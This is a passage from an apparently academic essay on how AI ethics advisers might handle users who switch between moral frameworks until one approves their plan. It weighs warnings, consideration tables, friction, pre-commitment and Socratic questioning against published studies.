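A warning creates false balance when it makes a fairly clear question look open. Suppose Maya asked whether she could invent a family emergency to get out of the first job. A utilitarian would approve of that lie if it did more good than harm, but it probably wouldn't in Maya's case, since she could simply tell the truth. If the adviser said that frameworks disagree about lying, she might think they disagree about her plan, when all five would reject it.

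An adviser can also make the opposite error and say nothing about disagreement because it mistakes a contested question for a settled one. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, give reason to expect this. They collected 1,618 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum as the ELEPHANT tests, and 51,776 judgements from its readers. To stop models from relying on memory, they had a model rewrite the posts and kept only those it no longer recognised as coming from the forum. They then put each dilemma to the models being tested as many times as it had human judgements, and compared how often models and readers called the behaviour acceptable.

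Of the individual systems, OpenAI's models came closest to readers, but still differed from them by an average of about 25 percentage points. A panel combining ten models' answers differed by 22. The models did well when at least 90% of readers agreed. When readers were almost evenly split, OpenAI's models were about 34 points off, and even the best models often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable".

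Part of this pattern is arithmetic. A model that always gives the majority's verdict will be 5 points off when 95% of readers agree and 45 points off when 55% do, even if its verdicts are equally good in both cases. But the result still matters for designing a warning, because a designer might try to detect disagreement by asking a model the same question several times and checking whether its answer changes. If the model answered "acceptable" every time, the adviser would give no warning about a question that divides people, which would suit a user who wanted approval.

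The models' responses also included a narrower range of values. Their ten most common values, led by autonomy, made up 81.6% of all the values in their responses, compared with 35.2% for the readers' ten most common. An adviser whose responses seldom include a consideration such as child welfare could easily miss a disagreement that depends on it.

Russo and colleagues reduced the gap by putting a different set of values in the model's instructions for each request, drawn from those that readers had mentioned when discussing similar topics. This cut the average difference from 22 points to 8, and from 31 to 5 on the dilemmas that divided readers most. The improvement might be smaller on new dilemmas, because the values came from readers' comments on the same collection. Still, the result suggests that an adviser should look for disagreement by reasoning from several starting points, as it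 would if it applied all five frameworks.

However, Reddit readers may disagree because they interpret the facts differently, so all five ethical frameworks might agree about a case that splits the forum. The models in the study, such as o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also well behind current ones. Before relying on a warning, a designer would have to compare a current model's verdicts under each framework with those of specialists.

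Accurate warnings can have mixed effects as well. In 2024, Zhuoran Lu, Dakuo Wang and Ming Yin reported three preregistered experiments on second opinions in AI-assisted decisions. When people always saw a second opinion beside the AI's recommendation, they relied less on the AI both when it was wrong and when it was right. When they could choose whether to ask for another person's opinion, those who asked sometimes avoided the AI's mistakes without rejecting more of its good advice.

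Unlike Maya's decision, those had right answers that the researchers knew. If the results carry over to moral advice, a permanent warning might make users doubt sound advice as well as bad. The benefit of letting people ask for a second opinion is less likely to carry over, because framework shoppers ask for one hoping for a different answer.

### Arranging a full display

With a full display, the designer no longer needs a threshold, because users can see how far the frameworks disagree. But the order may influence their conclusions. If the framework Maya asked for came first, she could stop reading there. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of trolley cases affected even philosophers' judgements, so the order of frameworks might affect hers. A random order would keep the designer from steering everyone towards one theory. It should stay the same whenever the same question is asked,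 though, or Maya could reload the page until utilitarianism came first.

Giving each framework equal space suggests that they are equally credible. A designer could instead set the space by how many philosophers support each theory. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki, 2023) cites a survey in which 32% favoured consequentialism, 31% deontology and 37% virtue ethics, so those three columns would be nearly equal anyway. Letting users set the space would be worse, because Maya could give less of it to the refusals.

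Five equal columns can also make one reason look like several. The employer's reliance on Maya's acceptance is the reason she may not withdraw under both contractualism and virtue ethics, and the Kantian argument about promises is closely related. Lawlor advises teachers to discuss utilitarian and deontological considerations rather than the theories themselves. A display could also show considerations instead of theories, as in this version for Maya.

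| Consideration | Counts for or against withdrawing | Frameworks that stress it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting the job was a promise | Against | Kantian ethics |
| The employer relied on her and turned other candidates away | Against | Contractualism, virtue ethics |
| Filling the post again will cost time and money | Against | Act utilitarianism |
| Colleagues have planned around her arrival | Against | Care ethics |
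| The extra pay would help her support her parent | For | Act utilitarianism, care ethics |

Act utilitarianism and care ethics both permit Maya to withdraw, but each also gives her a reason not to. A column with only the word "Permitted" would hide those reasons. Maya also has to weigh the reasons in this table, so she can't get an endorsement just by picking a theory. She could still exaggerate her parent's needs until they outweighed everything else, or count four rows against one as if all the considerations were equally strong.

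### Several mentors or one combined answer

Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, propose building several AI mentors, each trained in a particular tradition, such as a virtual Epictetus for Stoicism and a virtual Confucius. The mentors would argue with the user and perhaps with one another. Volkman and Gabriels compare them to interactive books. They would judge the system by how clearly, cogently and sensitively its users come to discuss moral questions, and do not expect it to deliver right answers.

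They acknowledge that a "bewildering array" of views may make moral improvement harder. They think this is how it should be, because people develop practical wisdom by working through difficult questions. Mentors who argue back would also make shopping take more work, since one could ask Maya why she gave up on Kant so quickly. But the user remains the "ultimate publisher and editor" of the conversation, so Maya could keep the utilitarian mentor's case and discard the rest. The proposal suits people who have the time and the wish to improve their judgement, whereas Maya needs to decide about a job offer.

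Takeshita and colleagues instead combined several theories into one ranking, using a system that is now mainly of historical interest. They trained three small language models on examples about utilitarianism, deontology and virtue, and each model scored the available options. To put the scores on a common scale, the system divided each theory's scores by their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are. It then ranked the options by expected moral value, with equal credence in all three theories.

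When there are only two options, this scaling discards how much is at stake. Suppose keeping the job scores 0 under utilitarianism and withdrawing scores 4. The standard deviation is 2, so the difference of 4 is scaled to 2. If withdrawing scored 400, the standard deviation would be 200 and the scaled difference would still be 2. With equal credences, the method becomes a majority vote. Applied to all five frameworks, it would favor Maya keeping the first job however badly her parent needed the money. The published method they followed avoids this by scaling scores against a broad range of typical actions, but they found it difficult to choose a suitable range.

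The combined system gave the expected answer to 82.3% of questions about everyday morality, compared with 71.5% to 77.1% for the separate models. Three doctoral students in philosophy compared it with Delphi, an earlier AI system that gave one answer to each moral question. All three said neither system would help an expert think about moral questions, and two said neither would help anyone else. Their main complaint was that the systems gave no reasons. The researchers had hoped that seeing each theory's output would serve as an explanation, but concluded that it did not.

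We don't know how ordinary users would respond to a modern chatbot that can write a page of argument for every verdict, and three students' opinions of a system from 2023 are weak evidence. Landes and colleagues argue that people become more motivated to act morally when an adviser inspires them than when it merely tells them how to act, which is another reason to go beyond bare verdicts. But giving reasons may not make users more discerning, since the advice in Krügel's bridge experiment was about as influential when it came without reasons.

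A combined verdict can also hide how hard a choice is. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) study people who judge by several priorities at once. Someone asked whether a trolley should spare her mother or 1,000 other people may have no answer because two strong priorities conflict. If the choice is between an old sandwich and a plastic bag, she may have no answer because she doesn't care. Forcing her to choose hides the difference between these cases.

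Flanigan and Si write about how software learns what people value, but a designer who combines frameworks faces the same problem. A near tie could mean that little depends on Maya's choice, or that the stakes are high on both sides. An adviser that reported only the winner wouldn't show her which was true. It should be able to tell her when strong considerations conflict and neither option clearly wins.

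### Whether seeing everything prevents selective use

The case for a full display assumes that Maya will find it harder to rely on one verdict when the other four are next to it. *If You're Going to Do Wrong, At Least Do It Right* (Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues, 2017) provides some evidence that comparison changes moral judgement, using a pair of trolley cases like Switch and Push. People who judge such cases separately mostly approve of diverting the trolley but not of pushing the man.

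When participants considered the cases together, Barak-Corren and colleagues found a different pattern, consistent with a principle that rejects acting in both cases. In later studies, participants who had to choose between two harmful actions preferred the one that saved more lives, even though they found it more repellent.

Judging the cases together made people more consistent but not necessarily more correct. If diverting the trolley is right, some participants gave up a correct judgement to make their answers match. The researchers also suggest that judging cases together might polarise opinion. In an article for managers, Tsay, Barak-Corren and colleagues recommend making choices side by side, partly because consistent decisions are easier to defend and less likely to change as new information arrives. Both would be disadvantages if the decision were wrong.

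In these experiments, each person judged two cases, whereas a full display shows five frameworks' verdicts on one case. Maya can read all five and conclude that utilitarianism is right and the others are wrong without contradicting herself. The findings better support a display that puts two cases side by side. It could include the earlier test of changing places with the employer by showing utilitarianism's verdicts on both her withdrawal and his dropping her. Maya would have to accept both verdicts, reject both or explain why the cases differ.

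Lawlor (2008), in *Against moral theories*, recommends a similar method for teaching. A teacher can discuss two issues together, such as how people treat animals and how they treat humans with similar mental capacities. Students whose views seem to conflict must give up one view or work to show that the two are compatible. Lawlor thinks they will try harder when both views matter to them than when the contradiction lies in an abstract theory. The same may be true of Maya, who would certainly care if an employer dropped her.

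People who see all the evidence may still weigh it unfairly. In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave 48 students summaries of two invented studies of capital punishment. Half of the students supported the death penalty and half opposed it. One study appeared to show that the death penalty deterred murder, and the other that it did not. The researchers varied which method went with which result, so neither result always had the better method. Both groups found the study that supported their view more convincing, and after reading the two studies, they said they held that view more strongly.

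Maya could read every word of a full display and still treat it in the same way, deciding that Kant is too rigid and utilitarianism is sensible. She might not become more confident, though. The students in the 1979 experiment reported how much their own views had changed, and later researchers who measured opinions before and after have often found that they did not harden. The finding that people judge welcome evidence less strictly has held up better.

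In a 1984 follow-up, Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston told some participants to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. This made participants' evaluations more even-handed, while telling others to be fair and unbiased did not. A display might reduce this bias by putting a similar question under each verdict, asking Maya whether she would find an equally good argument convincing if it supported keeping the first job.

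### The dispute over teaching ethical theories

For decades, many ethics courses have introduced several theories and compared what each implies about a case, which is similar to showing every verdict at once. *Anything Goes* (2005), a blog post by an ethics teacher, quotes the philosopher Annette Baier, whose essay on the subject appeared in 1985. Baier feared that such courses teach students that whatever they do in a difficult situation, "some theory will condone it, another condemn it". She thought that teachers might destroy what conscience their students had while trying to make them more reflective.

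The post calls this fear excessive and says that even a badly taught course is unlikely to turn students towards self-interest. But it partly supports her concern. It says that many students begin with little faith that argument can make progress in ethics, and that a course will confirm their doubts if it leaves them thinking every position can be defended.

Lawlor's objections in 2007 were partly practical. A short course has time only for caricatures of the theories, so students may dismiss moral philosophy as ridiculous. They may also think that ethics consists of picking a theory and following it to its conclusions. He compares this to a physicist who wants to understand motion and thinks he must first build a theory of everything. Lawlor prefers to argue about each issue directly. An adviser that took this approach with Maya would ask what accepting a job commits a person to and how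 far a parent's needs can override that commitment.

Benatar (2007), in *Moral theories may have some role in teaching applied ethics*, replied that Lawlor had overlooked some benefits of teaching moral theories. According to Lawlor's account of the exchange, Benatar thought that theories could expose assumptions students were already making, such as that only consequences matter. He also thought that teachers could prevent relativism by explaining that an unresolved disagreement does not make every view correct. He expected students to realise, too, that they did not know enough to choose among the theories.

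Lawlor accepted that teachers should make this point about disagreement, but he thought it would be almost as bad as relativism if students learned to say what a consequentialist and a deontologist would each conclude, and then gave up. He would rather ask a student directly whether she really believes only consequences matter. In *Teaching moral theories is an option* (2009), Benatar answered that he had never claimed theories were the only way to obtain these benefits. *How to teach moral theories in applied ethics* (2010) argues that Lawlor's criticisms should change how teachers present theories, but do not settle whether to teach them.

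The two sides are therefore closer than their papers' titles suggest. Benatar did not argue that every course must teach theories, and Lawlor allowed that longer and more advanced courses could include them. Both relied on argument and teaching experience, and neither measured how students behaved afterwards. Their dispute does identify two ways that showing every verdict could fail. A student can avoid giving an answer by saying "it depends on your theory", and Maya would use the list to find a theory that approves what she wants to do.

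*Exposure to moral relativism compromises moral behavior* (Rai and Holyoak, 2013) provides some experimental support for Baier's fear. In the first experiment, some participants read a relativist argument for tolerating female genital mutilation, while others read an absolutist argument against it. The relativist group was more likely to cheat in a raffle with a real prize than the absolutist group or a control group. The texts also differed in whether they asked readers to tolerate a serious harm, so relativism may not have been the only cause. In the second experiment, participants who read an absolutist definition of morality said they were less willing to commit petty theft than those who read a relativist definition.

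There seems to be no direct replication of either experiment, and related findings have replicated poorly. In one well-known study, students who tried to recall the Ten Commandments later claimed to have solved 1.45 fewer puzzles than students who recalled books they had read, suggesting that the first group cheated less (d = 0.48, according to the *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*). The Association for Psychological Science's *Replication Project Investigates Effect of Moral Reminders on Cheating Behavior* (2018) reports that a large group of researchers could not reproduce the result. In *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?*, Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues largely failed to replicate a finding that people cheat more after reading that free will is an illusion.

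Those failures are a reason to doubt that reading a short passage about morality makes much difference to honesty, though they do not refute Rai and Holyoak, who gave people different texts. Showing conflicting verdicts also need not promote relativism, since five theories can disagree about a question that has one right answer. An adviser could discourage relativism by saying that disagreement does not make every verdict equally sound, and then giving the best argument for each.

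### When a display informs and when it supplies excuses

Showing every verdict at once would save a framework shopper time. Maya would get her utilitarian endorsement with one request instead of three, along with a second endorsement based on care ethics. In the earlier model, about two thirds of wrong actions are permitted by at least one of five frameworks, so most people who wanted an excuse would find one. They would also see the refusals, but these would restrain only people who took them seriously or had to show them to someone else.

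Showing every verdict can help undecided users more than those who have already made up their minds. If Maya were undecided, she could see from the display that much depends on how far the employer had relied on her. She could then find out whether the runner-up was still available, which might matter under several frameworks. If she had already decided to withdraw, she would mainly learn which theory to cite.

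An adviser can't reliably tell an undecided user from a shopper, but a designer can choose a layout that helps the undecided user more. A row of bare verdicts is probably the worst choice, because a shopper can look for the word "Permitted" and stop. The table of considerations gives an undecided user more to think about and a shopper less to quote. The table would be better still with a parallel case beside it and a question asking the user how she would judge the same argument if it went against her.

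Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people who face a real decision to see bare verdicts, verdicts with reasons, or a table of considerations. They would record what each person wanted to do beforehand and did afterwards, including any effort to reduce harm to others. If people who saw the table were no more likely than the others to change their plans or make amends, designers would have little reason to prefer it.

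Until someone runs such a test, a designer could start with the warning and offer the table of considerations to users who want to know more. A shopper could open the table as easily as anyone else, but Maya would have to leave out the rows about the employer to use it as an excuse with him.

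## Resisting repeated switching

Even after a warning or a table of considerations, Maya can still ask for one framework after another. A designer could go further and make this switching harder. The table lists five ways to do this, from mildest to strictest.

| Measure | What the adviser must store or detect | How a user gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat earlier verdicts beside each new one | The verdicts it has given on this case | Start a new conversation, or copy out only the last answer |
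| Ask why she is switching | That she is asking about the same case under a new framework | Give any plausible reason, perhaps one that another chatbot wrote |
| Ask for a framework before giving any verdict | Her choice, and whether she made it before a verdict | Learn the verdicts from another product, then "choose" |
| Make her wait before trying another framework | The time of the last verdict | Use another product in the meantime |
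| Refuse further switches on the same case | A lasting record of the case, and a way to recognise it in other words | Change the details, the account or the product |

Repeating earlier verdicts hardly inconveniences an honest user. A chatbot normally receives the whole conversation with each new message, so it can repeat them without extra storage until the user starts a new conversation. Maya's utilitarian answer would include a reminder that Kantian ethics and contractualism forbade withdrawing. She could delete the reminder before showing the answer to the employer, but she would have to do so deliberately.

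The adviser cannot check the reason Maya gives for switching, so the question works best as a prompt to reflect, with no wrong answer. The adviser might ask whether she has any reason to prefer utilitarianism apart from its verdict on this job. Asking at every change of framework, even after a verdict she liked, would keep the question from sounding like an accusation. The question may still not be neutral. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, reports research in which thinking about the reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to moral norms but not to consequences. If Maya responded the same way, the question would draw her attention to her promise, and a utilitarian could fairly call that a bias.

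A delay gives a framework shopper more time to think but no new considerations. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 15-second wait did not protect philosophers from order effects. Friction has worked better against trusting an AI system too readily. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared several designs with 199 people making decisions about meals. A group of measures that included making people wait for the AI's suggestion, or decide for themselves before seeing it, reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. A framework shopper has a different fault, because she rejects advice until she gets some she likes. A longer wait could also hurt an honest user who has to answer the second employer by tomorrow.

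Some jurists bound believers to one school of law, and an AI adviser could similarly refuse further switches. It would then have to decide what counts as the same case. Suppose Maya writes back that the runner-up is still available. She may have called the employer and learned a relevant fact, or she may have made it up to get a new verdict. An adviser that sees only her description can't tell which.

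None of the five measures applies once she moves to another product, and the stricter ones give her more reason to move. The mildest, in which the adviser merely repeats its earlier verdicts, gives her little reason to leave, so it could reach more shoppers than the strictest.

### Experiments on committing in advance

Pre-commitment means settling on one framework, or on how to weight several, before seeing any verdict. It has more direct experimental support than the other measures, although the experiments were about hiring and sales advice, not ethical theories.

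Eric Uhlmann, who later led the experiments on victims' race and nationality, published three experiments on hiring with Geoffrey Cohen in 2005. Participants considered applicants for police chief, some of whom were streetwise while others had more formal education. They treated whichever strength the man had as more important for the job, but did not credit men and women with different strengths. The discrimination disappeared when participants had to commit to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's sex.

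That is close to what Maya does, since the participants saw whom a standard would favour and then chose the standard. But the finding about commitment comes from a single experiment, which could have missed some remaining discrimination. A convincing replication would need participants who still favoured the man, because commitment cannot remove a bias that people no longer have.

Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023), in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility*, studied a related kind of commitment with 9,323 participants. Each participant recommended one of two products to a client who knew neither product's quality. Product A paid the client $2 with probability 0.6. Product B paid $2 with probability 0.8 or 0.4, each equally likely. The participant saw the result of one random draw from B and earned a $0.15 commission if she recommended a particular product. If the draw was $0, B's expected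 payment to the client was $1.00, compared with $1.20 for A, so a participant whose commission was for B had to choose between her own interest and the client's.

In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned participants to learn about either the commission or the draw first. Among the 213 who faced a conflict of interest, 79% made the self-serving recommendation when they learned about the commission first, compared with 62% when they saw the draw first (p = .007). When the commission and the client's interest favored the same recommendation, order made no reliable difference (89% and 86%). Showing both pieces of information together had much the same effect as showing the commission first. Participants were fairer to the client only when they could judge the product before knowing what they stood to gain.

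The main experiment let participants choose the order. When the choice was free, 45% of the general online sample asked to see the draw first, as did 55% of those who said they worked in finance or law. The researchers then charged some participants $0.05, a third of the commission, for one order or the other. Thirty percent were willing to pay to limit their own room for self-serving judgement, and 41% to keep it.

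Participants who preferred to see the commission first had also made more selfish choices in a separate task. An optional pre-commitment setting would therefore appeal least to the people who most need it. The experiment is evidence that imposing the commitment would still affect people who want room to deceive themselves. Participants got the order they wanted 75% of the time. When they did, those who had chosen the commission first made the self-serving recommendation 19 to 20 percentage points more often than those who had chosen the draw first. When they did not, the gap disappeared, because the first group made that recommendation less often and the second group made it more often.

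Raising the stakes tenfold or a hundredfold did not significantly change the effect of order, so the effect was not just a product of tiny payments. But 62% of participants with a conflict still favoured themselves even after seeing the draw first.

The result is also harder to apply to Maya than it looks, because the participants who saw the draw first did not yet know which product would pay them. Maya already knows about the higher salary when she opens the adviser. Asking her to pick a framework at that point hides only the verdict from her, and she may guess it if she expects a utilitarian to be more sympathetic than a Kantian.

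An adviser could get closer to the experiment by asking for her framework when she first sets it up, before she has a decision to make. It could show her what several frameworks imply in unrelated cases, including some where the verdict would require her to give something up, and let her choose one or give weights to several. That choice would be the starting point when the job offer came. She might have chosen carelessly, or changed her mind for good reasons since, so she should be able to revise it. The adviser would only have to report the original choice and the revision, with the verdict under each.

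### What a detector would get wrong

An adviser that questions or refuses only suspected shoppers needs a way to detect them. Nobody has measured how common framework shopping is or built a tested detector for it, so the following figures are illustrative. Suppose that 10% of people who switch frameworks are shopping, and that a detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 20% of the rest. Among 1,000 people who switch, the results would be:

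| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not shopping | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 260 flagged users, or about 31%, are shopping. A flag is informative because it triples the probability of shopping from 10%, but an adviser that told flagged users they were looking for an excuse would be wrong more than twice as often as right.

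Refusing to answer these users would be worse than accusing them, because an honest user would lose the answer as well as being suspected. The adviser would turn away 180 honest users to stop 80 shoppers, or 2.25 for each shopper. That could be worthwhile only if stopping one shopper did more than 2.25 times as much good as refusing one honest user did harm. This is doubtful in a case like Maya's, because many of the 80 could go to another chatbot.

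A better detector would help. If it wrongly flagged only 5% of honest users, 64% of flagged users would be shopping. But the honest users it flagged would probably tend to be people like the donor, who changed theory in good faith after an unwelcome verdict. Practised shoppers would also learn to disguise themselves, for instance by asking for a general comparison of theories first. If the detector then caught only 40% of shoppers and still wrongly flagged 20% of honest users, only 18% of flagged users would be shopping.

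The adviser can repeat its earlier verdicts to all 1,000 users, and ask them an optional question about why they are switching, without first detecting who is framework shopping. Neither measure is unfair to the other 900. Any measure that would insult or harm a wrongly suspected user needs much stronger evidence than a pattern of requests can provide.

### Autonomy, paternalism and privacy

A user might object that she is entitled to decide which moral theory to live by, and that an adviser which obstructs her violates her autonomy. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, distinguishes two senses of autonomy. The first is having other options open, and any limit on switching reduces Maya's autonomy in this sense. Lara is more concerned with the second, self-determination, which requires a person to identify with the values behind her action after some rational consideration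 and to have enough self-control to act on them.

If autonomy is self-determination, unlimited switching does not guarantee it, because a user who adopts a theory for its answer may never have examined the theory. This answers the objection to questions and reminders, but it does not justify refusing to switch. Maya may have tried Kantian ethics first only because she had heard of Kant, and holding her to that choice would make her no more self-determining than letting her drop it.

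Lara's account of nudges helps in judging a delay. A nudge is a feature of the setting that steers people's choices without forbidding anything. Lara accepts nudges that make people more reflective, but objects to those that exploit mental shortcuts to push people towards a particular view. By this standard, a delay that gave Maya a question to consider would be acceptable, but one that made switching so tedious that she gave up would not. Lara is more worried about systems that learn from each user's past behaviour and adjust their influence in ways the user cannot see. An adviser would fit that description if it learned that Maya usually gives up after two questions and so always asked her three.

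The charge of paternalism is that the adviser restricts an adult for her own good. A designer can answer that the employer also stands to lose, so the aim is not only to protect Maya from herself. This answer works for promises and debts, but not for questions that affect only the user, such as whether she owes it to herself to continue a hobby. It also doesn't entitle the adviser to represent the employer, since only Maya came to it for help.

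Advisers could also let users restrict themselves, which almost a third of participants in the commission experiment would pay to do. For example, an adviser could offer to hold a user to one framework for a week. This would hardly be paternalistic, since the user would have asked for it. But the people who most want leeway would leave the setting off. A designer who thinks they should have it anyway could turn it on by default and let users turn it off, which keeps their freedom to choose but loses some of the benefit.

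Refusal coerces nobody, since Maya can still withdraw from the job or ask another chatbot, and someone might also defend it on that ground. But if she can get the utilitarian answer elsewhere in a minute, refusing to give it prevents very little. Refusal prevents more when she has no other source, which is also when the charge of paternalism is most serious.

Privacy is mainly an objection to the strict measures. To recognise a case in a later conversation, an adviser must keep a record of it, and people's moral problems involve affairs, illnesses, debts and quarrels with relatives. A partner who shares the device might read the record, or a court might demand it. Even the framework a person prefers could be revealing, and European data protection law specially protects data that reveal philosophical beliefs. To stop users from moving to another product, companies would have to share these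 records with each other, which seems far out of proportion to the harm of a doubtful endorsement.

A designer can answer much of this objection by keeping the list of verdicts within one conversation and deleting it when the user deletes the conversation. A longer-term record could stay on the user's own device, under her control, and contain only a short label for the case, the frameworks and the verdicts. Maya could then erase the two refusals whenever she liked, and a designer who respects her privacy has to accept that.

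### An adviser that asks questions and gives no verdict

All of these measures are for advisers that give verdicts. In 2020, Lara and Jan Deckers proposed an assistant that would question the user instead of giving a verdict. They modelled it on Socrates, who in Plato's dialogues asks people to define something such as courage and then questions their answers. The user would give a tentative answer to a moral problem, and the assistant would ask whether she had evidence for her factual claims, whether her key terms were clear and whether her conclusion followed from her reasons. It would also tell her what the main ethical theories imply about the issue. Lara's expanded version, SocrAI, would help her imagine how others think and feel, perhaps through virtual reality.

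Maya would have to start by explaining why she thought she could withdraw. The assistant might ask what she takes accepting a job to mean, how she knows the employer can easily fill the post, and how the employer would describe what she was about to do. It would then leave the decision to her. Lara argues that an adviser that only applies a user's values teaches the user little, so if it stopped working, she would decide no better than before. He expects that, after enough practice with SocrAI, the user will be able to question herself.

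Landes and colleagues support this design by distinguishing authority machines, which give moral advice for users to accept on trust, from inspiration machines, which give users something to think about and leave them to draw the conclusion. In one of their examples, a man can tell his friend that it is raining, and she can take his word for it, or he can point to the window so that she sees for herself.

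They give several reasons for people to think through ethical questions themselves rather than defer. Someone who understands why stealing from a friend is wrong can deal with new cases of theft that someone who has only been told it is wrong may not recognise. People also owe it to their community to use their own moral judgement, because a society in which everyone defers is worse at noticing when its authorities are mistaken. Finally, people develop virtues by practising them, which they cannot do if someone else does the thinking.

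This matters for framework shopping because Maya can cite an endorsement to the employer. She can tell him that utilitarianism permits her to withdraw, even if she doesn't understand why. He is unlikely to be impressed that an adviser asked her good questions.

But a system designed to avoid verdicts can still give them indirectly. Landes and colleagues suggest that an inspiration machine could tell a user that she is answering in line with the doctrine of double effect. If it told Maya that she was answering in line with act utilitarianism, she would have the endorsement she wanted. SocrAI has the same weakness, since its account of the main theories would include one that permits her to withdraw. Landes and colleagues recognise that wording alone is not enough, because a pointed question can work as an instruction and a blunt assertion can start someone thinking. The effect depends on how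 the user treats the output, and a shopper is looking for something to quote.

People may also not want to be questioned. Landes and colleagues acknowledge that people can find it uncomfortable or even infuriating to have their inconsistencies pointed out, and that they expect digital assistants to make life easier. Lara notes that Plato's Euthyphro breaks off his conversation with Socrates because he is in a hurry. Lara thinks users will cooperate more if the assistant makes clear that it has no doctrine to teach, but concedes that the willing users will be those who already value an examined life. Maya might break off the conversation, as Euthyphro did. If other framework shoppers did the same, a Socratic adviser could have very few of them among its users without having changed anyone's behaviour.

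The design is also no better for privacy. Lara and Deckers want their assistant to monitor the user's body, mental state and surroundings so that it can warn her when she is too tired or hungry to think well. That monitoring would collect far more information about Maya than a list of three verdicts contains.

### Whether questioning trains better rationalizers

Lara considers the objection that an assistant with no values of its own would train sophists, people who can argue well for any conclusion. He replies that the formal standards are demanding, because many moral positions fail once their defenders have to be consistent, use clear concepts and get the facts right. For example, someone who justified paying women less by saying that they work less hard would have to give up that justification when she saw evidence to the contrary.

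This reply works against bad arguments, but a framework shopper may have a good one. Lara accepts that several incompatible moral positions can pass his tests, and he wants the assistant to present as many of them as possible. Maya's utilitarian argument could be among them. It has no obvious contradiction, and she could strengthen it by finding out how quickly the employer can fill the post. She might end the conversation with the same conclusion, a better defence of it and more confidence in it.

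Kunda's account of motivated reasoning partly supports both sides. Questions could change Maya's mind by exposing a weak justification, but they could also help her build a stronger one, which would let her keep her conclusion.

Much probably depends on which questions the adviser asks. An adviser that mostly asked questions like "What is your best argument for withdrawing?" would be helping Maya build a case. If it asked "What could you learn about the employer that would make you stay?", she would have to name something that would count against withdrawing, and she might then go and check whether it is true. Questions about how she would judge someone else in her position are also harder to answer with a theory picked for the occasion.

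Researchers could compare the two kinds by randomly assigning them to people who face a real decision and have said what they want to do. If questioning only makes people better at rationalizing, independent judges should rate participants' arguments more highly afterwards, but participants should stick to their plans just as often when the facts they uncover count against those plans as when the facts support them. If questioning improves judgement, participants should change their plans more often when the facts are unfavourable.

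### Answering Maya's third request

A general adviser can borrow the Socratic questions without withholding the verdict. Suppose Maya has received the Kantian and contractualist refusals and now writes, "What would a utilitarian say?" The adviser might reply:

> An act utilitarian would probably let you withdraw if the extra pay helps you and your parent more than refilling the post harms everyone else. Withdrawing was wrong under Kantian ethics and contractualism, the two frameworks you tried earlier, because you had accepted the job and the employer had turned other people away as a result. Both facts are still true under utilitarianism. Does anything about utilitarianism convince you apart from this answer? You don't have to tell me, but one way to check is to ask whether you would accept a utilitarian defence from the employer if he had dropped you a week before you started because he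 had found someone better. It would also be worth finding out whether his second choice is still available.

The reply gives her the answer she asked for and includes no guess about her motive. An honest user could ignore the question about utilitarianism without losing anything. A shopper would also get the endorsement she wanted, but in the same message as the two refusals.

If Maya answered that her parent's rent was due and the company would manage, the adviser could take this seriously as a reason. It might ask whether the first employer would raise his offer, which could help her parent without breaking the commitment. If she admitted that she just didn't like the first two verdicts, it could suggest going back to them and considering the strongest objection to each. If she asked for care ethics next, it would apply that too and list all four verdicts, two for withdrawing and two against.
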